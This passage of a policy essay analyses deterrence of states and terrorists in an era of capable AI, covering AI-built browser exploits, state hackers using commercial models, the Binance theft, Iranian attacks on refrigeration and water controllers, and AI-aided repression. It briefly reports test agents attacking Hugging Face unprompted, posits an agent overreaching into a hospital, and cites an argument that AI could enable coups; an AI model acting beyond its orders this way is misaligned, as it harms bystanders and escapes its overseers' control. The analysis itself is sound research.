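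Skill is a larger obstacle, though AI is reducing it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) ran an experiment for Epoch AI, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, in which they gave the model GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have exposed the files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

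Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the attacker would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it. A few weeks earlier, Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open-weight in April. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws that some called "Black October", he mostly stood by this but was nervous about it. Irregular's results also suggest that open models are still unreliable attackers. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks but completed only three, and the simulations were simpler than a well-defended network.

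To build a biological weapon, the group would also need a laboratory, materials and people who can do the work, none of which a downloaded model provides. The lag therefore indicates only the earliest date at which AI could help such a group, and an attack might come much later or never.

Even a few months can be valuable to defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A few months is enough time to repair a web browser, but not an old control system in a power station that can't be shut down.

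### States that borrow their AI

States also gain capabilities that others developed. Iran and North Korea can't build leading models, but their hackers can use the same commercial services and open-weight models as everyone else. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at TrendAI, told LBC that "what matters is access", so state-backed attackers don't need to own the most advanced models.

TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* examines hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. (An "APT", or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient hacking group, often one working for a state.) LBC reports that CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group that American authorities link to the Revolutionary Guards, used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment and its factory-set passwords. Another Iranian group used Google's Gemini to research people and invent plausible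 reasons for contacting them.

TrendAI sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. Some of its evidence comes from investigations other companies had already published, including Anthropic's account of the Russian group that used Claude. Its cases show that these hackers use foreign AI, but not how much it improved their attacks.

One of TrendAI's cases shows why it is hard to cut such users off. A hacker was using an American AI service to steal passwords and move through a victim's network. When the service stopped working reliably, he switched to a Chinese one. TrendAI could not say with confidence who he was, and a criminal or terrorist could have switched services in the same way.

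Terrorists can get these tools the same way Iran's hackers can, by opening accounts under false names or downloading whatever a company publishes. Nobody decided that the hackers should have them and terrorists should not. North Korea's Kimsuky hackers were setting up language models on their own servers with freely available software that any armed group could install.

Remote access has one advantage over giving a government a copy of a model. If the government only sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, it doesn't hold the weights, so spies and disaffected employees in its ranks can't leak them. The government could still try to train an imitation on the model's answers, as any other customer could.

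### When "states only" is a real option

Restricting a capability to states can work only while nobody publishes an equivalent model, so every company able to build one has to keep its weights closed. The holders also need security that can stop both foreign spies and their own staff from stealing the model. A model that needs a lot of hardware is harder for a thief to run, but this protection weakens as smaller models improve.

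The states must also want to guard what they hold. They have the most reason to do so when their own enemies could use the capability against them. But motive alone does not keep a capability secure. The United States had strong reason to protect EternalBlue and still lost control of it, and Pakistan failed to restrain the man who ran its enrichment programme.

Each additional state that holds the capability could leak it. Suppose every state holding a model has a 5% chance of losing a copy each year, and the risks are independent. With *n* states and *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^(*nt*).

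| States holding the model | Chance of a leak within six months | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% |
| 10 | 23% | 92% |

The 5% is invented, and a poorly guarded state would be more likely to lose its copy than a careful one, but the table shows how much the importance of theft depends on the open-weight lag. If an equivalent open model appears after six months, as the cyber estimates suggest, theft from three states adds only a small risk before everyone has the capability, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right to fear open release more than theft. If no company publishes an equivalent, as might happen with a model trained on secret weapons research, theft becomes the main danger, and sharing the model with ten states instead of three makes a leak within five years very likely.

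## State attacks too small to provoke retaliation

A state that keeps its AI systems secure and arms no proxies can still use those systems for its own attacks. If it fears retaliation, it has reason to prefer sub-threshold attacks, which stay below the level of harm above which a victim would respond with serious force or comparable penalties (the retaliation threshold). Deterrence theorists worried about such attacks long before anyone could carry them out by computer, and some thought the fear of nuclear war would make them more common.

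### The stability–instability paradox

Snyder set out the argument in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". If two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither will start a nuclear war on purpose, and neither believes that the other would start one over a border raid. The nuclear threat therefore gives little protection against raids, and a government can raid its rival more safely. The political scientist Robert Jervis later stated the idea more generally, saying that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it is at lower levels of violence. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox.

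The Kargil war is a common example. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The next year Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts on the Indian side. India drove them back in fighting that killed hundreds of soldiers on each side, but it did not send its own forces across the line. Pakistan may have expected its new weapons to limit India's response, and perhaps they did, but not enough for Pakistan to keep the posts.

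The paradox holds only if both governments are confident that a small fight will stay small, and Jervis doubted that they could be. A local commander may exceed his orders, or a government may mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. If leaders fear this kind of escalation, the danger of nuclear war discourages border raids as well. Theory alone can't settle whether nuclear weapons encourage small attacks more than they discourage them.

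Rauchhaus (2009), in "Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis", found the pattern that the paradox predicts. Two nuclear-armed states were far less likely than other pairs to fight a war, but more likely to get into military disputes short of war. Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined the question in "Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict" and found that pairs of nuclear states did not differ significantly from other pairs in how often they fought wars or clashed at lower levels.

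The disagreement is mostly about statistics. Very few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and wars are rare among all pairs. When a category contains no wars at all, a standard regression can produce an implausibly large effect. Bell and Miller pointed out that the earlier result implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight, and they used methods better suited to rare events. With so few cases, even counting Kargil as a war or not can change the result. The effect of nuclear weapons on disputes short of war is also hard to isolate. India and Pakistan clashed repeatedly before either had the bomb, so their later clashes may owe more to that earlier quarrel than to the weapons.

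North Korea also carried out small attacks long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1968 it captured an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*, and sent commandos to kill South Korea's president. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people on board. Its first nuclear test came nearly four decades later. Nuclear weapons may have made such attacks safer for North Korea.

### Low-level conflict in cyberspace

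Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke apply the paradox to hacking in "Coercion through Cyberspace" (2018). States constantly spy on, steal from and sabotage one another through computer networks, but very few cyberattacks have caused serious physical destruction. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that the states best able to do great damage also have the most to lose from retaliation and from breaking networks they use themselves, so they keep their attacks limited and ambiguous. This version of the paradox requires only two governments that would both lose from an open conflict, whether or not they have nuclear weapons.

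The retaliation threshold also seems to be higher for cyberattacks than for bombs. In "Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains" (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to hypothetical attacks, and found them less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack, even when its effects were the same as those of a conventional attack. Experienced officials were similarly reluctant in war games at the US Naval War College that Schneider studied. Opinions about hypothetical attacks could change quickly after real deaths, but if the pattern holds, a state can do more damage through software than with bombs before another country retaliates with force.

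Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett go further in "Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace" (2017), arguing that governments should disrupt hackers continuously instead of relying on deterrence. A government that relies on deterrence waits, and counts it a success when nothing happens. In cyberspace, they argue, rivals are always in contact and there is always some activity, so waiting gives the advantage to whoever keeps acting. US Cyber Command adopted continuous disruption in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

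Their view is easier to reconcile with deterrence theory than the title suggests. The threat of retaliation can explain why states have not used cyberattacks to cause mass deaths, even if it does almost nothing to deter theft and sabotage.

### North Korea's theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, probably the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two private firms that trace cryptocurrency blamed a North Korean group within a day. On 31 October the FBI also blamed the group, which it calls TraderTraitor. Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

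The FBI (2025) had already blamed this group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The FBI identified the group within a week of that theft, but this did not deter it from stealing four times as much twenty months later.

The likely reason is that the theft was worth far more than any penalty North Korea could expect. By mid-November the American government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*. A later Justice Department statement, reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, put the total frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion, which leaves up to about $3.4 billion. The hackers will probably keep less, because laundering costs money and investigators may freeze more.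 But even half the remainder would be a very large sum for the regime, since South Korea's central bank has put the North's annual output at roughly $30 billion.

The penalty fell far short of what deterrence required. Suppose the regime was 95% sure that the FBI would identify it and certain that Washington would respond with new sanctions costing it $100 million. Its expected punishment was then $95 million. Perfect attribution would have raised that to $100 million, about 3% of the $3.4 billion gain. To deter the theft with the same 95% chance of identification, the penalty would have had to cost the regime almost $3.6 billion.

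Washington has few penalties of that size left other than force, because it already restricts nearly all dealings with North Korea. The country's recorded foreign trade in 2024 was worth less than $3 billion and was almost entirely with China, so only Beijing could impose an economic penalty on the scale of the theft. President Trump also weakened the threat of a penalty by questioning the FBI's finding on the day it appeared. Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," and notes that he often draws attention to his past diplomacy with Kim.

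AI's part in the theft is unclear. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account. In June an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded malware instead. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they posed as recruiters and tricked another employee into downloading an infected "assignment". On 20 October they used that employee's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. Nine days later they ran the script that carried out the theft.

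The hackers therefore used AI as bait in June and an internal AI tool as part of their route in October. Binance did not say what the tool was or how the hackers used it, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the figure in the title is in Australian dollars). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes the problem as a flaw in the tool. The hackers may also have used AI of their own to plan the operation or write the malware, but a flaw in the victim's AI system is not evidence that they did. North Korean hackers were already stealing cryptocurrency with fake job offers years earlier.

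A less famous case has better evidence of AI use. In November the FBI blamed North Korea for a scheme called FaceStealer, which used deepfake videos and fraudulent online meetings to steal more than $400 million over 18 months.

### Iran-linked attacks on industrial equipment

Attacks in 2026 disrupted water systems, refrigerators and at least one power generator in the United States and Europe. Press reports linked most of them to Iran, but some of the accusations were much stronger than others.

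On 26 and 27 July hackers broke into equipment at more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. They targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, valves and other machinery. Weiss (2026) reports in *FBI probes suspected Iranian cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* that the hackers tried to change settings and passwords to stop operators from using the automatic controls. Staff switched to manual operation. Some towns told residents to boil their water, but officials reported no contamination and no interruption of supply. American officials suspected Iranian-backed hackers but called this assessment preliminary.

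They had reason for suspicion. In April the FBI and five other federal agencies had warned, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking such controllers. In a July update, the FBI and its partners said that the attacks had caused disruption and financial loss in a few cases. These official accusations came out before the attack in Minnesota, so they concerned only earlier ones.

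The evidence linking Iran to the four-day shutdown of a small British generator in July is weaker, since it comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Telegraph. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirming only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". The shutdown did not affect the wider grid.

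During the summer, refrigerators and freezers also overheated at shops on American military bases. US officials privately suspected Iran, but the Pentagon did not even confirm publicly that a cyberattack was the cause, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

France made the only formal accusation. On the night of 11 October, hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 sites, most of them supermarkets. Shops threw away tonnes of food, and at least 15 fires broke out. On 9 November, the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that also uses the name CyberAv3ngers. The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges* lists the evidence: the computers used in the sabotage, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. Iran called the accusation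 baseless.

In early November a similar attack hit more than 100 businesses in about ten other European countries, where some staff found their freezers set to 50 °C. France's accusation does not cover this second attack, and no government had publicly blamed anyone for it by late November.

It is also unclear whether the hackers used AI in the refrigeration attacks. The security company Recorded Future has followed the CyberAv3ngers group for about nine months. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*, reports that its researchers found signs that the group had installed LiteLLM, a program that gives access to many AI models through one interface. They also saw computers probably associated with the group communicating with servers that host Anthropic's Claude. Recorded Future believes that the group or an affiliate was probably behind two recent waves of attacks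 on European industrial systems. But it has not independently linked the group's computers to the refrigeration attacks or established that the attackers used AI in them.

These cases are weak evidence about the stability–instability paradox, which concerns rivals who avoid open war but fight at a lower level. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it had been at war with the United States since February. It was already firing missiles at American bases, so an attack on a water system in Minnesota added little to the war. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that geopolitical events explained more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI did.

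France is a better test, because it had largely stayed out of the war. Iran had something to lose by attacking it openly and may have chosen refrigerators because France would not go to war over spoiled food. The attack could also have been a warning. Arab News' *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran’s shadow war* quotes a European security source who said Iran had threatened consequences in Europe if the United States and Israel resumed major bombing. Or the hackers may have chosen an easy target, since the maker of many of the affected units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software.

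### How AI could multiply small attacks

AI can make a small attack worthwhile by reducing the staff and time it requires. Suppose a government values sabotaging a chain of shops at 6, but the sabotage requires staff and time worth 5. The net gain is 1, so an expected punishment of 2 deters the government. If, with AI, the sabotage requires staff and time worth only 1, the net gain rises to 5 and the government attacks despite the same expected punishment.

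The same saving makes little difference to a very large attack. If the attack is worth 15, cutting its cost from 5 to 1 raises the net gain only from 10 to 14, still far below the expected punishment of 72 in the earlier example. Below the retaliation threshold, however, punishment is weak, and the effort involved may have prevented more attacks than the fear of retaliation did.

Acquiring specialist knowledge used to be a large part of that effort. To sabotage an industrial refrigerator, a hacker has to learn how its controller works, and few hackers know much about refrigeration. Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of research in 28 minutes for about $6. The research was on equipment made by Danfoss, one of the brands hit in the autumn. Claroty sells protection for industrial systems, so it has an interest in alarming customers, and its staff knew what to ask for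 and could recognise a correct answer. Even so, the claim shows why hackers might now attack equipment that was once too obscure to be worth studying.

AI also lets the same people run more operations at once, and victims may not be able to keep up. Five French military, intelligence and cybersecurity bodies investigated the October attack together, and four weeks passed before France accused Iran. A government can't do that for a hundred attacks a year. It will investigate the worst ones and leave the others unexplained, so attackers are less likely to be identified when they carry out the smaller attacks that AI makes easier.

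The damage can then add up without any single attack crossing the threshold. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in one day of the French attack. If a government would respond forcefully to a single attack costing €1 billion, an enemy could instead do €1.2 billion of damage through thirty attacks that each do €40 million.

A victim could respond to the combined harm of many small attacks rather than to each one. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) recommend treating deterrence of such attacks as cumulative, so that a government shapes an adversary's behaviour over years and does not judge its policy a failure after one attack. French investigators did something similar when they listed earlier Iranian operations. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos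 de 700 supermarchés* (2026) mentions attacks on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in 2023 and on a video display company during the 2024 Paris Olympics.

But a government that retaliates for accumulated harm has to choose when to respond, and the attack that finally provokes it may look trivial to everyone else. It also has to show that the same enemy caused most of that harm. If the United States had added up Iran's attacks in 2026, it would have had to decide whether to include Minnesota, where US officials called their assessment preliminary.

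This accumulated harm matters when comparing states with terrorists. A hostile government that would never release a pathogen may still steal and sabotage every month, and it can pay people to do so for decades. Ranking recipients only by the worst thing they might do leaves out most of that harm.

### When a small attack becomes a large one

An attacker can't always control how much damage it does. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread around the world. Physical sabotage can go wrong too. The hackers who attacked the French refrigerators may have wanted only to spoil food, but if one of the 15 fires had spread to flats above a shop and killed the residents, France would have been under pressure to do much more than impose sanctions. The November attacks also affected refrigerators at the French national blood service. It lost no blood, but staff had to move some to other cold stores.

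The more attacks a state carries out, the more likely it is that one will accidentally kill enough people to provoke retaliation. If each attack has a hypothetical 1% chance of doing so, a hundred independent attacks have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A state that uses AI to run many small operations may therefore lose the safety that made each one attractive.

Handing decisions to AI agents adds to the danger. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to. An agent ordered to disrupt shops might also reach a hospital that uses the same refrigeration controllers, and the agent's operators might not notice until afterwards.

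A victim can also misread an intrusion that does no damage. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan explains that spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it begin with much the same steps. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for war. Recorded Future had a similar problem in late November, when it found active computers that were associated with the CyberAv3ngers group and looked ready for use. It saw no new targets and could not tell whether another attack was coming.

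Jervis's doubt about the stability-instability paradox applies here too. If governments worry about losing control of escalation, that risk should make them more careful even with small attacks. But a government that has carried out fifty small attacks without serious consequences may come to believe that the next one is safe too.

### Responses short of force

Victims have several ways to respond without military force. Vonk and colleagues built a model to compare such measures. Each has a cost, may make an attack less likely, and may reduce the damage if one happens anyway. They took their estimates partly from experts because measuring how well such policies work in practice is very hard.

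A simplified example shows why reducing damage matters so much. Suppose that without any response there is an 80% chance of an attack that does 100 units of damage, so the expected loss is 80. Sanctions cost 1 and lower the chance to 75%. Better defences cost 5 and leave the chance at 80%, but reduce the damage to 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 × 100 | 80 |
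| Sanctions | 1 + 0.75 × 100 | 76 |
| Better defences | 5 + 0.80 × 40 | 37 |

Defences perform far better in this example, even though they deter nobody. But the numbers are invented, and large sanctions against a government that trades widely might do better.

Iran and North Korea are poor targets for sanctions because they have already lost most of what sanctions can take away. France expected the European Union to approve new measures against Iran on 14 December, according to The Times of Israel's *France says it expects EU to issue sanctions on Iran in December*. All 27 member states have to agree. The EU had already punished Iran several times in 2026, and in February it formally listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026). Two of the three men France accused had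 been under American sanctions since 2024, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

Criminal charges have a similar limit. French prosecutors have asked for international arrest warrants for the three men, but Iran is unlikely to hand the men over. The warrants may still keep them from travelling and make the unit less attractive to young engineers who hope to work abroad. Prosecutors can do more about helpers in other countries. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five people in the United States and Ukraine who had helped North Koreans get remote jobs under false identities. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Moves to Forfeit $15M From NKorea Hackers* (2025) reports that the schemes affected more than 136 American companies. Davis and Jenkins recommended much the same approach to terrorists' financiers.

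Seizing stolen money reduces the attacker's gain whether or not the attacker fears punishment, and it has become much more effective. In 2023 another North Korean group, APT38, stole about $382 million in four thefts, and two years later prosecutors were trying to recover about $15 million of it, or 4%. In the Binance case, governments and companies froze, seized or returned about 46% of the money within a month. The share was higher because investigators began freezing funds within minutes.

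However, the hackers may adapt next time by converting what they steal into ether faster. Much of the frozen money was in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar, whose issuers can block individual accounts. Nobody can block ether in the same way, and the FBI saw the hackers convert most of what they stole into it.

Counter-operations, which persistent engagement favours, attack the hackers' own tools and servers. The FBI seized the online infrastructure behind FaceStealer, along with more than 900 webcam videos of victims. In 2018 US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread propaganda during the American midterm elections. Such operations can stop a campaign for a while, but hackers can rent new servers, and FaceStealer had already been running for 18 months when the FBI acted. The other country could also misread a military operation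 inside its networks, a risk Buchanan describes.

The remaining option is defence, and much of the defence needed against the industrial attacks is simple. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* reports that, after the attacks on American water systems, the FBI advised operators to take controllers off the public internet, restrict access to them and strengthen passwords.

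Defence is harder against a persistent thief. Binance said it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the 58th attempt, the company stopped 98% of them, but the one that succeeded brought in up to $3.4 billion, an average of up to about $59 million across all 58. Few attempts can have cost nearly that much, so North Korea has a strong incentive to keep trying.

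Small organisations struggle even with the simple measures. A butcher or a town waterworks may have nobody who knows that its equipment is online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) describes the November wave as similar to the attack in France. The wave came three weeks after the French attack, which had by then been in the news across Europe, and hackers still found refrigerators from Portugal to Finland that they could control.

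## State use of AI against its own people

France could investigate the attack on its supermarkets, accuse Iran and ask its allies for sanctions. When a government uses AI against its own people, the victims have no state to protect them in this way, because the police and courts that should defend them are carrying out the repression.

When a state uses AI against its own people, the deterrence condition, a × r × C > B, is hard to meet because retaliation (r) is unlikely. Identifying the responsible government (a) is easy, since it is clear, for example, which government runs the police in Tehran. But the victims have little means of retaliating, and other governments seldom have enough at stake to risk a war or give up trade for them. The United States kept troops in Cold War Europe as a tripwire, but no foreign government does the same for people whom a dictator is likely to imprison.

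A state's own deterrent lowers *r* further. North Korea's nuclear weapons discourage other states from invading, even to free the people in its prison camps. The gain from repression, *B*, can also be very large, since a ruler may believe that protesters will overthrow him if he doesn't stop them. Suppose he is certain to be blamed but sees only a 10% chance of retaliation, which would do him 100 units of harm. His expected punishment is 10 units, so it won't deter him if he values staying in power at 90.

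### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons there a "red line". On 21 August 2013, sarin killed more than 1,000 people in suburbs of Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes but postponed them in September, and the United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them, and by August 2014 other countries had destroyed the stockpile it had declared.

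Under the threat, President Bashar al-Assad gave up weapons that he would probably have kept otherwise, but the attacks continued. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, examined 498 reports of chemical attacks and found enough evidence to confirm 336. It attributed about 98% of the confirmed attacks to the Assad government and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90% of the confirmed attacks came after the sarin attack of August 2013.

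Assad's forces relied mostly on chlorine, which is cheap and easy to obtain because it has ordinary uses such as purifying water. Helicopters dropped it in improvised barrel bombs. Medical workers counted 188 deaths from chlorine and more than 5,000 injuries. The gas is heavier than air, so it sank into the basements where people were sheltering from conventional bombs. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that chlorine was part of a strategy of punishing whole towns until they surrendered, and that the strategy worked. Chlorine killed far fewer people than sarin, so each attack was less likely to make international headlines, and Assad could keep using chemical weapons while staying below the threshold for retaliation.

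The United States retaliated twice for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2017 it fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In April 2018 chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town outside Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian government sites.

The 2017 strike did not stop the chemical attacks, but the 2018 strikes may have done more to deter them. The 2019 study lists no confirmed attack after Douma, and *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) dates the last reported one to May 2019. But by then Assad had retaken many of the places he had been gassing, so he also had less use for chlorine. Even a fully successful red line would have protected Syrians only from gas, while conventional bombs, sieges and prisons killed far more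 of them.

In this war the state used chemical weapons about forty times as often as Islamic State did. The difference partly reflects the state's helicopters and factories, so it doesn't show that Islamic State was more restrained. But it is a reason not to assume that the terrorist group will always be the one to use a banned weapon.

### The responsibility to protect

In 2005 United Nations members accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a government manifestly fails to protect its own population, other states can act through the Security Council, by force if necessary. The Council decides case by case, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

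In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's troops were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO's bombing stopped them but continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had abstained in the vote, complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate, and later vetoed several resolutions on Syria. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and North Korea has cited Gaddafi's fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. Intervening to protect Libyans may therefore have made other dictators more determined to deter intervention in their own countries.

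The UN Security Council did not intervene when Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. It also has not acted over Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on Xinjiang.

Threats outside the UN have not worked reliably either. On 2 January 2026, President Trump warned that the United States would come to Iranian protesters' rescue if their government killed them. Within days, Iranian security forces carried out one of the bloodiest crackdowns in the country's modern history. The government later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths in the unrest, including members of the security forces, and human rights groups gave higher figures. The United States attacked on 28 February, citing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes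 among its reasons. Iran's leaders may have doubted Trump's threat or feared the protesters more.

### Whether the International Criminal Court deters killing

Punishing leaders personally is another possibility. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in 2002, can try individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has no police force and relies on governments to make arrests.

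Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. They used media-based counts of the civilians each government or group had killed on purpose. They looked for deterrence both from fear of prosecution and from fear of informal penalties, such as losing foreign aid or public support.

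The study found that governments that had ratified the court's treaty killed about 47% fewer civilians than similar governments outside the court. Killings also fell when the court became more active. One additional investigation a year for three years was associated with about 43% fewer deaths. The effect of ratification was larger where a government depended on aid or where human rights organisations were growing.

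Governments that already planned to behave better may have been more willing to join the court, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Jo and Simmons controlled for democracy, civil war and past use of human rights trials, and got similar results when they compared members with closely matched non-members. They concede that these methods can't account for unmeasured differences. *Deterring Atrocities* acknowledges that some scholars have disputed whether the court deters at all, while others have added evidence that it does.

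Rebels were harder to deter than governments. Jo and Simmons (2017) corrected a coding error that had duplicated some of the rebel data in their study of the International Criminal Court. After the correction, rebels in countries that had joined the court appeared to kill more civilians, and the effect of the court's investigations on rebels was only marginally significant. The results for governments did not change.

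This finding somewhat supports the idea that states are easier to deter than non-state actors, even when the victims are their own citizens. But the states that matter most here are the least exposed to the International Criminal Court. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined it. The Security Council can refer a non-member to the court, but China can veto any referral, as it and Russia did for Syria in 2014. None of the three governments depends on Western aid. The study counted killings, so it can't show whether the court discourages a government from tracking or imprisoning people.

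### What restrains rulers at home

Rulers who don't fear other governments may still fear their own people and staff. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not shoot. In 2024 Assad's army, which had fought for him for 13 years, gave up one city after another to advancing rebels, and he fled to Moscow.

A commander's refusal to act against protesters does not always save them. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded a Chinese army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. The leadership arrested him and found other commanders who would carry out the order.

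A ruler who needs many people to cooperate runs a greater risk that some will refuse. Suppose a crackdown requires ten commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If automation reduces the number to two, the chance rises to 81%. Real commanders watch one another, so the first refusal can lead to more, and a ruler gains a lot by finding and removing the first doubter early.

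A ruler can use the same AI tools to monitor dissidents and his own officers. Facial recognition lets the police identify people in a crowd and arrest them at home later. Software that predicts who will protest lets the police detain organisers beforehand. Automated penalties, such as blocking someone's travel, take effect without an official who might have chosen not to enforce them.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

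*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that such tools work. It examines whether unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest.

Researchers used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial recognition AI, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other public security bodies. In one 2018 purchase, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

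When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

An economic slump or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used local weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether anyone joins in, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Unrest attributable to the weather was followed by an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

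Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so simply comparing AI purchases with later protests could make it look as if AI causes unrest. The researchers instead measured how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in prefectures with different amounts of AI. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring 20 additional incidents would bring about 15. The effect fell by about half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

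AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies bought did not have this effect, so good management or technical sophistication in local government probably doesn't explain it. But the estimate is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The data don't show what happened to individuals, so nobody knows how many stayed home out of fear and how many the police had already detained. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

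They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. A government with fewer officers on the street relies on fewer people who might refuse orders and side with a crowd.

The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of their first security contract in an area with unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on domestic repression can therefore help fund technology that other governments later buy.

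### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments can use facial recognition to identify protesters, but they still need people to arrest them. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if more capable AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

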